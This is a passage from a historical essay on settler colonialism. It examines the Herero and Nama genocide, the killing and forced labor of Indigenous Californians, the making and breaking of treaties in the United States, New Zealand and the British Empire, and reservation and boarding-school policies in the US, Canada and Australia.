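The government in Berlin gave command of the war to Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha, who had fought in East Africa and China but did not know the colony. When he arrived, Leutwein urged him to negotiate and told him the colony would need the Herero as workers. Trotha replied that South West Africa was supposed to be a colony for white settlers, who should do the work themselves.

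On August 11, German troops attacked a large part of the Herero nation, including families with their herds, near the Waterberg plateau. Most of the Herero broke out and fled east into the Omaheke, where there was very little water. The Germans shot stragglers and occupied the water holes along the Omaheke's edge. Major Ludwig von Estorff, who led one of the pursuing units, found dead cattle heaped around wells that people had dug in desperation. He proposed letting the survivors surrender, but Trotha refused.

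On October 2, Trotha ordered the Herero to leave the colony. His soldiers were to shoot any Herero man they found there, armed or not, and to drive off women and children by firing over their heads. Because the Germans held the water holes, people could flee only into the desert, where thousands died of thirst. Two days later Trotha wrote to the general staff in Berlin that Leutwein and other experienced colonists considered the Herero essential as labor. He disagreed and wrote that "the nation as such must be destroyed", or driven from the country if that proved impossible.

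Emperor Wilhelm II revoked the order in December. German History in Documents and Images' *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)* mentions a public outcry in Germany. Zimmerer thinks he revoked it mainly because it was failing. Typhus and malaria had weakened the troops, who could not watch the whole edge of the desert, and small groups of Herero kept slipping back. The army also needed men in the south, where the Nama had gone to war in October.

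Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the general staff, approved of Trotha's aim but concluded that Trotha "does not have the power to implement" it. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, objected that the order was unchristian and would harm the colony's economy and Germany's reputation. Officials in Berlin therefore gave some weight to the value of Herero labor, but this did not stop the killing until the army was already struggling to continue it.

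### Forced labor in the camps

Early in 1905 the army began putting Herero prisoners in what it called concentration camps, and Nama prisoners later joined them. The camps supplied workers to the army, the government and private companies. Erichsen found that prisoners had to do hard, unpaid labor whatever their age, sex or health, and that in some camps as many as 70 percent died. The army recorded 7,682 deaths between October 1904 and March 1907, or 30 to 50 percent of everyone it had interned.

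The deadliest camp was on Shark Island, off the port of Lüderitz. As many as 27 people died there in a day. Almost 500 men started blasting rock to build a quay, but so many fell sick or died that the work had to stop. The missionary Emil Laaf wrote that the army gave prisoners dried beans and peas they had no way to cook, and flour unsuitable for baking bread.

Like the settlers on Hispaniola with short-term grants, employers had these prisoners only temporarily, so they had little reason to keep them healthy. But some officials also wanted the prisoners to suffer. The deputy governor, Hans Tecklenburg, acknowledged in 1905 that the deaths were an economic loss but expected the suffering to discourage another uprising for generations. According to Laaf, the regional commander said that no Nama would leave Shark Island alive while he was in charge. When Estorff took command of the colony's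 troops in 1907, he moved the camp to the mainland, and the death rate fell sharply.

### How many people died?

Nobody counted the Herero before the war, but estimates usually range from 60,000 to 80,000. A German census in 1911 counted 15,130. That implies a fall of 75 to 81 percent, though a small part of it is due to people escaping to British territory or to the north.

Estimates of Herero deaths range from about 40,000 to 80,000, though German History in Documents and Images gives 65,000 as a high figure. The 80,000 estimate would require a prewar population of at least 95,000 Herero, which is more than most historians think there were. About 10,000 Nama died, roughly half of their population.

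In 2021 the German government recognized the killings as genocide. Some historians had argued that they were not, because the German army was too weak and disorganized to carry out an extermination. Zimmerer answers that people can commit genocide without absolute power over their victims.

### Military habits or racial aims?

Historians who agree that the killing of the Herero was genocide still disagree about why it happened. Isabel Hull, in *Absolute Destruction*, mostly blames the German army's habits. Its officers had learned to seek total victory in a decisive battle and to regard negotiation as weakness. When the Herero escaped at the Waterberg, the officers knew only how to pursue them harder. In Hull's account, troops were already killing without restraint during the pursuit, before Trotha put the policy in writing.

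Zimmerer objects that she neglects ideology. He argues that Trotha arrived believing in a coming "race war" and intending to destroy the Herero, and that the fighting only gave him the chance. He also places the genocide within a wider colonial project, in which settlers expected to rearrange the country and its people as they pleased.

Zimmerer quotes Trotha's remark about annihilating rebellious tribes "with rivers of blood", but this is weak evidence of a plan because Trotha wrote it in November 1904, after the order. His argument with Leutwein about labor is better evidence because it took place before the battle. However, it shows only that he was willing to lose the Herero as workers, which would also have happened if he had expelled them.

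The sociologist Matthias Häussler had access to Trotha's unpublished diary. According to Grawe's (2023) review of his book *The Herero Genocide*, Häussler concludes that Germany did not plan the campaign as a genocide and that Trotha turned to extermination only after military failure. In the diary, Trotha's shame turns to anger and then hatred because people he considered inferior had defied him. Häussler also blames settlers and ordinary soldiers, who sometimes committed violence without orders.

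*An Unresolved Issue* (Eckl, Häussler and Akawa 2024) summarizes a later chapter in which Häussler finds that Trotha was more flexible toward the Nama and even tried to make peace. That is hard to explain if he was simply carrying out a plan for race war. The timing of the order therefore favors Hull and Häussler, but the army's habits do not explain why its officers so readily treated women and children as enemies. The racism Zimmerer describes seems necessary to explain that.

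### The shortage of workers afterward

The government took almost all Herero and Nama land and cattle. Under rules introduced in 1907, Africans over seven had to carry passes and could not own land or livestock without permission. The survivors had few ways to live except by working for Germans.

Even so, employers could not find enough workers. In a chapter of Eckl and colleagues' book, Wolfgang Werner found that violence on the farms kept labor scarce until German rule ended in 1915. Africans moved between wage work and living off the land when they could. Mines and railways recruited thousands of Ovambo men from the far north, where Germany had little control. Leutwein, whom Berlin had pushed out in 1904, complained that Germany had spent several hundred million marks to destroy the colony's cattle economy and two-thirds of its African workforce.

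### California before the gold rush

Spanish missionaries founded 21 missions along the California coast, beginning in 1769. Indigenous people who accepted baptism could not freely leave, and they did nearly all of the farming, herding and building. Disease killed so many of them that the missions constantly needed new recruits. Mexico broke up the missions in the 1830s, and ranchers took over much of the land and many of the workers. Phillips describes in *Vineyards and Vaqueros* how important Indigenous labor was to Los Angeles and nearby ranches.

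Farther north, a Swiss immigrant named John Sutter built an estate in the Sacramento Valley, where fewer than 300 white people lived among more than 20,000 Indigenous people in 1847. He employed up to 600 Indigenous workers at harvest. The title of Hurtado's *Saved So Much as Possible for Labour* (1982) comes from Sutter's advice to an overseer about livestock thieves. Sutter wanted them punished severely, but he did not want to destroy people whom landowners needed.

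Sutter paid in metal disks that workers could spend only at his store, where a plain shirt cost about two weeks' work. When he was short of workers, he sent armed men to capture more. He also hired workers out to other settlers and, by his own accounts, paid off almost a third of a $2,198 debt to one merchant this way.

Hurtado thinks this work weakened Indigenous communities even though the settlers wanted to preserve their labor supply. In 1840, while the men of one Nisenan village were harvesting for Sutter, raiders killed five people there and kidnapped the women and children. An 1846 census found 107 males for every 100 females among people who lived in their own villages, but 85 males and 18 females among Sutter's regular workers. The imbalance was partly due to Sutter recruiting men, but a population with too few women could not easily recover from epidemics.

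### Gold and the arrival of other workers

In January 1848, workers building a sawmill for Sutter found gold. Ranchers took Indigenous workers to the diggings. That summer, an American official estimated that Indigenous workers made up more than half of the approximately 4,000 miners.

Indigenous workers in California did not remain valuable to colonizers. The non-Indigenous population grew from about 14,000 in 1848 to 380,000 in 1860. Most of the newcomers mined for themselves and thought it unfair that ranchers could profit from crews of poorly paid workers. In 1849, miners from Oregon killed Indigenous people near the sawmill, including some who worked there. Like the settler workers Englert describes, these miners wanted Indigenous workers gone.

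Mining also filled the rivers with mud, which killed fish, and settlers' livestock ate the seeds and acorns that people lived on. Hungry people took cattle, and settlers attacked their villages in retaliation, much as in Australia.

### Forced labor and militia campaigns

In April 1850 California passed the Act for the Government and Protection of Indians, which made it easier to force Indigenous people to work. A white person could have an Indigenous person arrested for loitering, and officials could then sell the prisoner's labor to the highest bidder for up to four months. An employer could pay a convicted person's fine and make that person work it off. Settlers could also obtain custody of children and keep the children's earnings.

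News & Review's *A shameful past* describes California's labor system as a combination of convict leasing and debt labor, modeled on Mexican practice. In 1860 the legislature expanded it to let employers hold adults as well as children as "apprentices" for years.

Kidnappers soon began supplying this market, often killing parents to take their children. Settlers took an estimated 10,000 to 27,000 Indigenous people for forced labor, including 4,000 to 7,000 children. Demand for labor therefore caused some of the killing, as it had in the Carolina slave trade.

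The same state government paid for campaigns against Indigenous people. In January 1851 the governor, Peter Burnett, predicted that war would continue "until the Indian race becomes extinct". The historian Benjamin Madley counted 24 state militia campaigns between 1850 and 1861, which killed at least 1,340 people. California raised about $1.5 million for the campaigns, and Congress later repaid most of it. In one campaign, in and around Round Valley in 1859–60, Walter Jarboe's company reported killing 283 people in about five months, and Jarboe billed the state $11,143.

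Madley estimates that settlers, militias and American soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Indigenous Californians from 1846 to 1873. The physiologist and historian Sherburne Cook estimated about 4,300 violent deaths, and Gary Clayton Anderson thinks there were no more than 2,000. Anderson calls what happened ethnic cleansing, whereas Madley calls it genocide.

By Madley's figures, California's Indigenous population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000. The killings he counted caused 8 to 13 percent of that decline. Disease, hunger, forced labor and a fall in births caused most of the rest, but settlers were partly responsible for these too, since they had separated many families and taken the land people relied on for food.

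### Revenge, command and replacement

At least three things could explain why colonizers destroyed people whose labor they used: they wanted revenge, the people making the decisions would not suffer from losing workers, and other workers arrived.

Revenge contributed to the killing in both places. After the Herero rising, false rumors spread that hundreds of German men, women and children had been killed and mutilated. In California, the ranchers Andrew Kelsey and Charles Stone starved and beat Pomo workers near Clear Lake, and some of the workers killed them in December 1849. The following May, American soldiers attacked a Pomo camp on an island in the lake. Their commander reported at least 60 dead, and other estimates are much higher. Many of the victims had nothing to do with the ranchers' deaths.

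But Leutwein faced the same rising as Trotha and still wanted to keep the Herero alive, which makes the second explanation stronger in South West Africa. Leutwein governed a colony that needed workers, while Trotha had come to win a war and went home in November 1905. Grawe's *The Prusso-German General Staff and the Herero Genocide* (2020) adds that the general staff protected Trotha from critics, partly to preserve the army's prestige. In Esteban and colleagues' model of mass killing, the people who decide whether to kill would also lose the victims' output, but Trotha would not have lost it.

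Estorff is a partial exception. He was a career officer with no farm or mine to run, but he had served in the colony before the war, and he called Trotha's policy "as foolish as it was cruel".

The third explanation does not fit South West Africa. Trotha imagined that white settlers would do the work, but too few had arrived, and the colony was short of labor for the rest of German rule.

Replacement fits California much better, because killing increased as hundreds of thousands of newcomers made Indigenous workers less necessary. But the newcomers also wanted the land, so the timing alone cannot show how much it mattered that Indigenous labor had become less valuable. The second explanation also applies in California, since state and federal money paid for campaigns that gave local settlers land but could take workers away from ranchers.

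In 1863, settlers around the town of Chico demanded the removal of all Indigenous people, and soldiers marched 461 of them across the mountains to Round Valley. Only 277 completed the journey. The Mechoopda, many of whom worked on the large ranch of John Bidwell, a former employee of Sutter's, were able to stay. Their work probably helped them partly because Bidwell was rich and politically influential enough to protect them.

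Hurtado found a similar pattern among the Nisenan, whose land contained both gold and good soil. Some who survived the 1850s became a familiar part of mining and farming settlements, but as a poor minority on the margins of white society.

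## Could treaties or distant governments protect Indigenous peoples from settlers?

In 1851 and 1852, American officials signed 18 treaties with more than 100 Indigenous nations in California. The nations agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. At the urging of California's senators, the Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret until 1905. The nations lost their land without compensation. Senator John Weller explained that some of the promised land contained gold, and that "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders" once miners wanted it.

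A treaty or law that held settlers back could have protected Indigenous peoples whether or not anyone needed their labor. Governments promised many such protections. Some delayed settlers for decades, and courts have enforced a few of them more than a century later, but most failed once settlers wanted the land and had the power to take it.

### Why governments signed treaties

A weak government had good reasons to negotiate. War was expensive, and Indigenous nations could side with a rival empire. Buying land also helped settle who owned it. Colonists who bought overlapping tracts from different sellers could spend years in court. If the government bought the land first, it could sell them a title that nobody else would dispute.

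Britain, and later the United States, allowed only the government to buy Indigenous land, and the Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* in 1823. The rule stopped some fraudulent private deals, but in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), the law professor Eric Kades argues that it mainly kept land cheap. He imagines two buyers and two one-acre tracts, each of which will resell for $3. If the buyers agree not to bid against each other, each gets a tract for 2 cents and gains $2.98. If they compete, the price rises to a dollar and each gains only $2. But a buyer who secretly breaks the agreement gets both tracts and gains $4, so the agreement is unlikely to last. When the government is the only buyer, no rival can bid up the price.

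In 1793 a confederacy of Indigenous nations in the Ohio country told American commissioners that they would sell land "to whomever we please". They also suggested that the United States give the poor settlers the money it was offering for the confederacy's land, plus what it would spend on an army, so that the settlers could live elsewhere. The United States instead sent the army, which defeated the confederacy the next year.

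### Raid or trade?

*Raid or Trade?*, by the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), models the choice between fighting and buying. Each side compares what it expects to gain from war with what it could get from a bargain.

Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to both the settlers and an Indigenous nation, and each would lose 20 by fighting a war over it. If both think the settlers have a 70 percent chance of winning, the settlers expect to gain 70 − 20 = 50 from war, and the nation expects to gain 30 − 20 = 10. Both would do better than this if the settlers bought the land for any price between 10 and 50.

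Now suppose the government sends an army that taxpayers elsewhere pay for. The settlers expect to gain the full 70 from a war, so they will not pay more than 30 for the land. The two sides can still make a deal, but the nation will get less.

They also have less room to disagree about who would win. If the nation thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, it will not sell for less than 40. Settlers would accept that price if they had to pay for their own war, but would rather fight if the army were free to them.

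Professional soldiers may also benefit from war. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemic against federal policy, quotes Anderson and McChesney on "a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare".

Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles by decade to support the model. New York Times columnist John Tierney summarized the counts in a passage quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles soared while treaties ceased. Access Genealogy reports 1,065 clashes between regular troops and Indigenous people from 1866 to 1891.

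Kades's main criticism is that raid or trade is a "false dichotomy", because American officials used threats, bribes and fraud to get treaties signed. In 1809 Miami leaders asked William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, to pay them what Americans paid one another for land. He threatened to "extinguish the council fire", in effect to end peaceful relations. James Gadsden, who negotiated an 1823 treaty with the Seminoles, admitted that they would never have agreed to it unless they thought the United States could force them to. A large number of treaties is therefore weak evidence of voluntary trade. Many treaties were signed in the 1830s, including the one the army used to justify expelling the Cherokee.

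Kades does agree that open war was the exception. New England's colonists fought only two wars in their first century, when they acquired most of the region. War wasted lives and money, and one or two defeats usually convinced Indigenous nations that they would lose another. In his view, colonizers used whatever mixture of payment and force was cheapest. (Some colonizers did not count the cost, as Trotha showed in South West Africa.)

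The timing of the standing army is another problem. Tierney dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and the Independent Institute to 1865, but the United States had regular troops from the start. Ablavsky (2014) found that Georgia ratified the Constitution to get federal help in its war with the Creek, so as early as 1788 frontier settlers wanted other taxpayers to pay for their fighting. The army also shrank by about half in the decade after 1867, while it was fighting constantly on the Plains, though it remained larger than before the Civil War.

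The army's growth coincided with settlers' arrival on the Plains, where many nations moved with the bison and no single leader could commit everyone to a treaty. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) gives the prediction about price some separate support, concluding that the United States used its military strength to pay less for Indigenous land.

### How treaty terms changed

In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, the political scientist Arthur Spirling (2014) measured how American treaties changed. He collected about 600 treaties and later agreements from 1784 to 1911, used software to compare their wording, and placed them on a scale from mild to harsh. He used well-known examples to interpret each end of the scale.

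One study found that the terms of U.S. agreements with Indigenous peoples did not become much harsher after Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. They had already become harsher in the 1820s, once the United States was powerful enough to demand more.

This timing fits with Indigenous nations losing Britain and Spain as possible allies after the War of 1812. But a treaty's wording is only a rough guide to how the government treated people. Catalano (2018), in *Digitally Analyzing the Uneven Ground*, found that officials often copied language from earlier treaties, so some similarities may come from habit. Some nations, such as the Lakota, were also still strong enough to get good terms after the 1820s, which an average doesn't show.

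Congress ended treaty-making mostly because of a dispute between its two houses. The Senate ratified treaties, and the House of Representatives resented having to pay for promises it had not approved. In 1871 the House prevailed, and Congress declared in a single sentence of a spending bill that the United States would no longer recognize any Indigenous nation as a power with which it could make treaties. Existing treaties remained law. Officials kept negotiating agreements, but both houses now had to approve them, and Congress could act without any agreement.

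### The Black Hills

In the 1860s the Lakota and their allies fought to close a road that ran through their hunting grounds to the Montana goldfields. The army abandoned its forts there. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie in 1868, the United States promised the Lakota and other Sioux nations the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Great Sioux Reservation, which included the Black Hills of what is now South Dakota. Nobody could give up any of it unless three-fourths of the adult men signed. Teaching American History's *Are Treaties Perpetual?* explains that this rule was meant to prevent a small group from signing the land away, as had happened to the Cherokee.

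In 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led an expedition into the hills with miners, who found gold. More miners followed, and at first the army tried to keep them out. In 1875 the government offered to buy the hills for $6 million, but Lakota leaders refused. Late that year President Ulysses S. Grant secretly decided to stop keeping miners out. The government then ordered Lakota hunters onto the reservation, although the treaty let them hunt beyond it, and sent troops after those who did not come. Lakota and Cheyenne warriors killed Custer and more than 200 of his men in June 1876.

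Congress responded by cutting off the reservation's food until the Lakota gave up the hills. Hunting could no longer feed everyone, but only 10 percent of the adult men signed the agreement to cede the land, according to the Supreme Court decision published by FindLaw. Congress took the hills anyway in 1877.

The United States government tried to buy the Black Hills, failed, and within two years took them by threatening the Lakota with hunger. Custer's defeat improved the Lakota bargaining position only briefly, because the United States could keep replacing its soldiers while the Lakota were running out of bison.

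The Supreme Court made such seizures easier in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche also required three-fourths of the men to agree before anyone could give up reservation land. Federal commissioners failed to get enough signatures to break up the reservation, but Congress broke it up anyway in 1900. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued and lost. The justices held that Congress could break a treaty with an Indigenous nation, and that courts had to presume it had acted in "perfect good faith". By then the government had opened about 2 million acres to settlers.

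### What treaties later secured in court

In the 1980 Black Hills case, the Supreme Court refused to presume good faith. It ruled that the United States owed the Sioux nations the value of the hills in 1877, which a lower court had put at $17.1 million, plus a century's interest, for a total of about $105 million. The nations refused the money because they had never agreed to sell. By 2011 the fund had grown to $1.3 billion, according to PBS's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011), and the nations still refused it, although Pine Ridge, one of the reservations entitled to a share, had unemployment above 80 percent. Fortune (2024) reported that they were still refusing it and that a Lakota youth organization had bought 40 acres beside Bear Butte, a sacred site near the hills.

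Other nations regained the use of resources through their treaties. *Indian Canon Originalism* discusses a rule that the Supreme Court first announced in 1832, under which courts read treaties in the way most favorable to the Indigenous nations that signed them. In 1974 a federal judge held that treaties from the 1850s entitled nations in western Washington to up to half of the region's salmon catch. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that Ojibwe people could still hunt and fish on land they had ceded in 1837, and that President Taylor's removal order of 1850 had not ended that right.

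In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Court ruled five to four that the Creek reservation in Oklahoma still existed under criminal law. Congress had broken many of its promises to the Creek but had never clearly abolished the reservation. Neither these decisions nor the Mabo ruling in Australia made settlers' descendants give up their homes or farms. Judges were more willing to enforce old promises when doing so would not undo the settlement of the country. Still, treaties gave nations promises to enforce, which the California nations whose treaties the Senate had rejected did not have.

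### The Treaty of Waitangi

New Zealand's settlers took longer to overcome the treaty with the Māori. In 1840 there were about 2,000 Europeans in the country and perhaps 80,000 Māori, many of them armed with muskets. Britain wanted to control its settlers and keep France out, but had no army there that could conquer the islands.

The English version of the treaty says that the chiefs gave Queen Victoria "sovereignty". The Māori version, which nearly all of the more than 500 chiefs signed, uses a word closer to "governorship" and guarantees the chiefs' full authority over their lands. Chiefs could therefore think they had gained a governor for the settlers without giving up their own power. In both versions, Māori kept their land unless they chose to sell it, and the Crown had the first right to buy. (The wording was unstable even in English. A University of Nebraska–Lincoln project compared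 43 English versions.)

Britain gave New Zealand its own parliament in 1852. The property test for voting excluded most Māori men because they owned land collectively. By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori, and two years later a disputed land purchase led to war. At the war's height, about 10,000 British soldiers were fighting there. Their commander, Duncan Cameron, came to believe that colonists wanted the war mainly for the land. His view fits the raid-or-trade model, which predicts that settlers will be more willing to take land by force when someone else pays for the army.

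In 1863 the colonial parliament authorized the confiscation of land from "rebels". The government took more than 3 million acres, including land owned by Māori who had not fought, and later returned or paid for part of it. A new court also replaced collective ownership with individual shares, which were easier to buy. Māori owned most of the North Island in 1860 and about a quarter by 1910. In 1877 a judge called the treaty "a simple nullity".

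In 1975 Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal to hear claims that the government had broken the treaty, and ten years later Parliament let the tribunal consider events back to 1840. The tribunal mostly makes recommendations, but its work has led to negotiated settlements. In 1995 the government apologized to the Waikato people for the war and confiscations and gave them land and money worth NZ$170 million, far less than they had lost.

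### The New Laws of 1542

Treaties depended on both sides keeping their word. Colonized peoples could also hope for help from the distant imperial government, which usually had less to gain from any one piece of land than the settlers did.

Bartolomé de las Casas held an encomienda before becoming the best-known critic of the system. In 1514 he gave up his Taíno workers in Cuba, and he later became a Dominican friar. He also proposed bringing enslaved Africans to the Caribbean to spare the Taíno, which he came to regret. Back in Spain, he told King Charles I that the settlers were killing the king's subjects.

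Under the New Laws, settlers could no longer enslave Indigenous people for any reason. Officials and clergy had to give up their encomiendas at once, and other holders could not leave theirs to their children. Encomenderos in Peru rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of the conqueror of the Incas, and killed the viceroy in battle in 1546. In Mexico, the official sent to enforce the laws suspended the most unpopular parts after settlers and even some friars protested. Las Casas became bishop of Chiapas, where he refused absolution to slaveholders, and the settlers made his position so difficult that he left within two years.

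Charles had already restored the right to inherit encomiendas in 1545. A new royal representative won back many rebels by announcing this concession and offering pardons. He had Pizarro executed in 1548, but then distributed encomiendas among settlers who had supported the king.

The laws did have some effect. Officials in Mexico freed more than 3,000 enslaved people in the 1550s, and encomenderos never got the permanent, hereditary rights they wanted. When the encomenderos offered to buy these rights from Philip II, native lords in Peru authorized Las Casas and another friar to outbid them by 100,000 ducats. The lords could make this offer because their communities produced wealth, and the king was receptive because he wanted their tribute for himself. Spanish protection lasted partly because the king profited from these communities.

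### The Royal Proclamation of 1763

After defeating France, Britain tried to avoid another war with the Indigenous nations west of the Appalachians, some of which had joined Pontiac's war against the British. King George III's proclamation of October 1763 reserved the land beyond the mountains for them and ordered settlers already there to leave. Only the Crown could buy the land, at a public meeting with the nation concerned. The next year, leaders from 24 nations met British officials at Niagara and accepted a system of nation-to-nation land sales.

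Land speculators ignored the proclamation or waited for it to lapse. George Washington, one of them, privately called it "a temporary expedient to quiet the minds of the Indians" and had an agent look for good land beyond the line. Poor families moved across the line anyway. Soldiers burned settlers' cabins in western Pennsylvania in 1766 and 1767, but people came back.

Britain hoped that taxes such as the Stamp Act would help pay for its troops in America, but the colonists refused to pay them. By 1768 Britain was withdrawing from many western forts to save money. British officials also moved the line themselves. At Fort Stanwix that year, they bought a huge area south of the Ohio River from the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois), although the Shawnee hunted there and had not agreed to sell.

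Independence gave power to the people the proclamation was supposed to restrain. The new government also tried for a time to keep squatters out, with similar results. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, Kentucky militiamen murdered a Shawnee chief who was carrying an American flag and a copy of the treaty that protected his land. In Canada, which stayed British, officials continued to buy land through treaties, often on poor terms. The proclamation remains part of Canadian law, and Indigenous nations have used it in court to argue that they still own land they never ceded.

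### Protectors and the Myall Creek trial

After Britain abolished slavery, some abolitionists turned to the treatment of Indigenous peoples. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the abolitionists in Parliament, chaired the Select Committee on Aborigines. In its 1837 report, the committee said that settlement had been disastrous for most native peoples. It distrusted treaties between such unequal parties because it thought they would only create pretexts for disputes. It wanted governors and the British government, rather than colonial legislatures, to protect Indigenous peoples, because the legislatures represented the settlers in conflict with them.

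In 1838 Britain ordered a protectorate for Aboriginal people in the Port Phillip District, which later became Victoria. George Augustus Robinson, who had persuaded many Aboriginal Tasmanians to leave for an island in Bass Strait, became chief protector. He and four assistants had to live among Aboriginal people, learn their languages and defend their rights across an area nearly as large as Great Britain. Meanwhile, the government went on licensing squatters to graze sheep there, and massacres continued. The squatters and their newspapers attacked the protectorate as a waste of money, the colony's legislative council cut its budget, and the government closed it at the end of 1849.

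The Myall Creek case shows how hard it was to convict settlers of murder. In June 1838, twelve men tied up and killed at least 28 Wirrayaraay people, many of them women and children, at a station in northern New South Wales. The station's manager reported the killings, and Governor George Gipps sent a magistrate, who arrested eleven of the men, all current or former convicts. The twelfth, John Fleming, the only one who had never been a convict, escaped.

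Local landowners paid for the defense. In November a jury took about 15 minutes to acquit all eleven men of murdering one of the victims. The attorney general immediately charged seven of them with murdering a child, and a second jury convicted them. Gipps had them hanged in December, despite petitions and protests. The government released the other four. The prosecutor had wanted an Aboriginal witness against them, but courts did not accept evidence from people who could not swear a Christian oath.

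The trial depended on a manager who reported the crime, a convict who testified and a governor who accepted that he would become unpopular. Settlers hid later killings more carefully, and convictions remained very rare.

### Why distant governments gave way

Distance gave settlers time to occupy land before the government at home could respond. A governor in Sydney usually waited at least eight months for a reply from London, by which time a flock could have moved far beyond the last legal boundary. Spanish officials could delay an order from the king with the formula "I obey but do not comply," which acknowledged the order while asking him to reconsider it.

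The metropole also had to pay to enforce its orders, and its taxpayers got little in return. Governments could use soldiers more easily against Indigenous people than against settlers, whom they needed as voters, taxpayers or militiamen. In the 1860s, the US Army was responsible for keeping settlers off reservations and Indigenous people on them (Welty 1938). But an officer risked his career by firing on miners and might be promoted for fighting the Lakota.

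Settlers controlled the courts and local administration. After the British Parliament allowed colonies to accept unsworn Aboriginal evidence, the New South Wales Legislative Council rejected bills to admit it in 1844 and 1849, and the colony did not change the law until 1876.

As settlers became more numerous, they demanded self-government, and the imperial government usually granted it. When Western Australia received its own parliament in 1890, Britain tried to keep control of Aboriginal affairs. The colony's constitution required it to spend £5,000 a year on Aboriginal welfare, or 1 percent of its revenue once revenue exceeded £500,000. A gold rush then made 1 percent a large sum. Colonial politicians campaigned against the clause, and Britain let them repeal it in 1897. In Southern Rhodesia, Britain kept a veto over laws that discriminated against Africans but approved the Land Apportionment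 Act, which set aside half the country for Europeans.

### Where imperial rule slowed settlers

Imperial rule may have restrained settlers, but its effect is hard to isolate. Settlers in New Zealand took land faster after they gained self-government, but by then they were also more numerous, and British soldiers helped them win the war. Comparing colonies is also difficult because Britain tended to keep direct control where few settlers lived. Fijians kept most of their land under a British governor, but with so few settlers there, they might have kept much of it anyway.

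Imperial rules could have legal effects later even when settlers ignored them at the time. In 1848 the colonial secretary, Earl Grey, told New South Wales that squatters' leases should not stop Aboriginal people from hunting and gathering food on the land. Squatters often drove them off anyway. But Australia's High Court relied partly on the history of these limited leases when it ruled in 1996 that a grazing lease did not necessarily extinguish native title.

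Bechuanaland, now Botswana, is a clearer case of a distant government preventing settler rule. In 1895 Britain planned to hand it to Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, which already ruled Southern Rhodesia. Three Tswana rulers, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, toured Britain, speaking to church and temperance groups. The colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, agreed to keep their lands under the Crown if they accepted a tax and gave up a strip for a railway. A few weeks later, Rhodes's men launched a failed invasion of the Transvaal from the territory, and Britain dropped the rest of the transfer too. After 1910 it also resisted South Africa's repeated requests to take over Bechuanaland. Much of the country was too dry to attract settlers, so Britain lost little by refusing them.

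## What did survival on reservations and under protection mean?

In 1900 the United States census counted about 237,000 Indigenous people, close to the population's lowest point. Most lived on reservations. The government had largely stopped fighting them and fed many of them, but its officials decided where they could live, what they could do with their land and who raised their children. Indigenous people in Canada and Australia lived under similar rules.

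### Agents, passes and permits

On the American Plains, officials controlled people mainly through food. Commercial hunters had nearly wiped out the bison by the mid-1880s, so people who had once fed themselves depended on beef and flour from a federal agent. The agent could withhold rations from anyone who disobeyed, and people often needed his permission to leave the reservation. From 1883, federal rules banned ceremonies such as the sun dance. For a time, the government also divided the reservations among Christian denominations and let them nominate the agents (Newland, 2024, *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report Vol. II*).

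Canada's Indian Act of 1876 made most First Nations people (Indigenous people other than the Inuit and Métis) wards of the government. In 1882 Prime Minister John A. Macdonald told Parliament that officials were saving money by refusing people food until they were "on the verge of starvation". After an uprising on the prairies in 1885, agents there stopped people from leaving their reserves without a pass, although no law allowed this. Farmers on reserves needed a permit to sell their grain. Some had begun to compete with settlers, and for several years officials discouraged them from using machinery.

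Australia's colonies, and later its states, appointed protectors or protection boards. In Queensland, an 1897 law let officials send Aboriginal people to reserves and keep them there. Aboriginal women soon needed permission to marry non-Aboriginal men. Protectors collected many Aboriginal workers' wages, and the workers had to ask for their own money. In 2019 the state agreed to pay A$190 million to settle claims over these wages. Employers in Queensland wanted Aboriginal workers, so protection there was partly a way to supply cheap labor.

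### Taking the children

All three governments took large numbers of children from their parents. In the United States, one purpose was to get land. The Department of the Interior's *Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (2022) quotes a Senate committee's later summary of federal policy. According to that summary, officials considered replacing Indigenous culture the "cheapest and safest way of subduing" Indigenous peoples, and they expected people who lived by farming to be content with less land.

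Many parents refused to send their children away. An 1893 law let officials withhold these families' rations, even those a treaty had promised. In 1886 an agent reported that police had to chase Apache children "like so many wild rabbits". Soldiers took 104 Hopi children in 1890, and when Hopi leaders refused to give up more, the army held 19 of them on Alcatraz Island for most of a year.

Boarding schools cut children's hair, gave them English names and punished them for speaking their own languages. By 1926 more than 60,000 children, over 80 percent of those of school age, were in these schools, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Federal Investigation Finds At Least 973 Children Died*.

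Newland's investigation identified 417 federally supported schools that operated between 1819 and 1969, and at least 973 children who died while enrolled in them. Newland acknowledged that the true death toll was higher, because records were missing and the investigation excluded church schools that received no federal support. The Standard's *At least 3,100 Native Americans died in US boarding schools* reports that The Washington Post later documented 3,104 deaths between 1828 and 1970. President Joe Biden had apologized for the schools in October 2024.

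Canada sent about 150,000 children to residential schools. In 2015 its Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the system part of a policy of "cultural genocide" (Passafiume, 2026, *Canadians mark fifth annual National Day for Truth and Reconciliation*). The commission identified 3,200 deaths. It blamed "unnecessarily high death rates" on the government's determination to keep costs low (quoted in CTV News, *Aboriginal children at residential schools often buried in unmarked graves, report reveals*).

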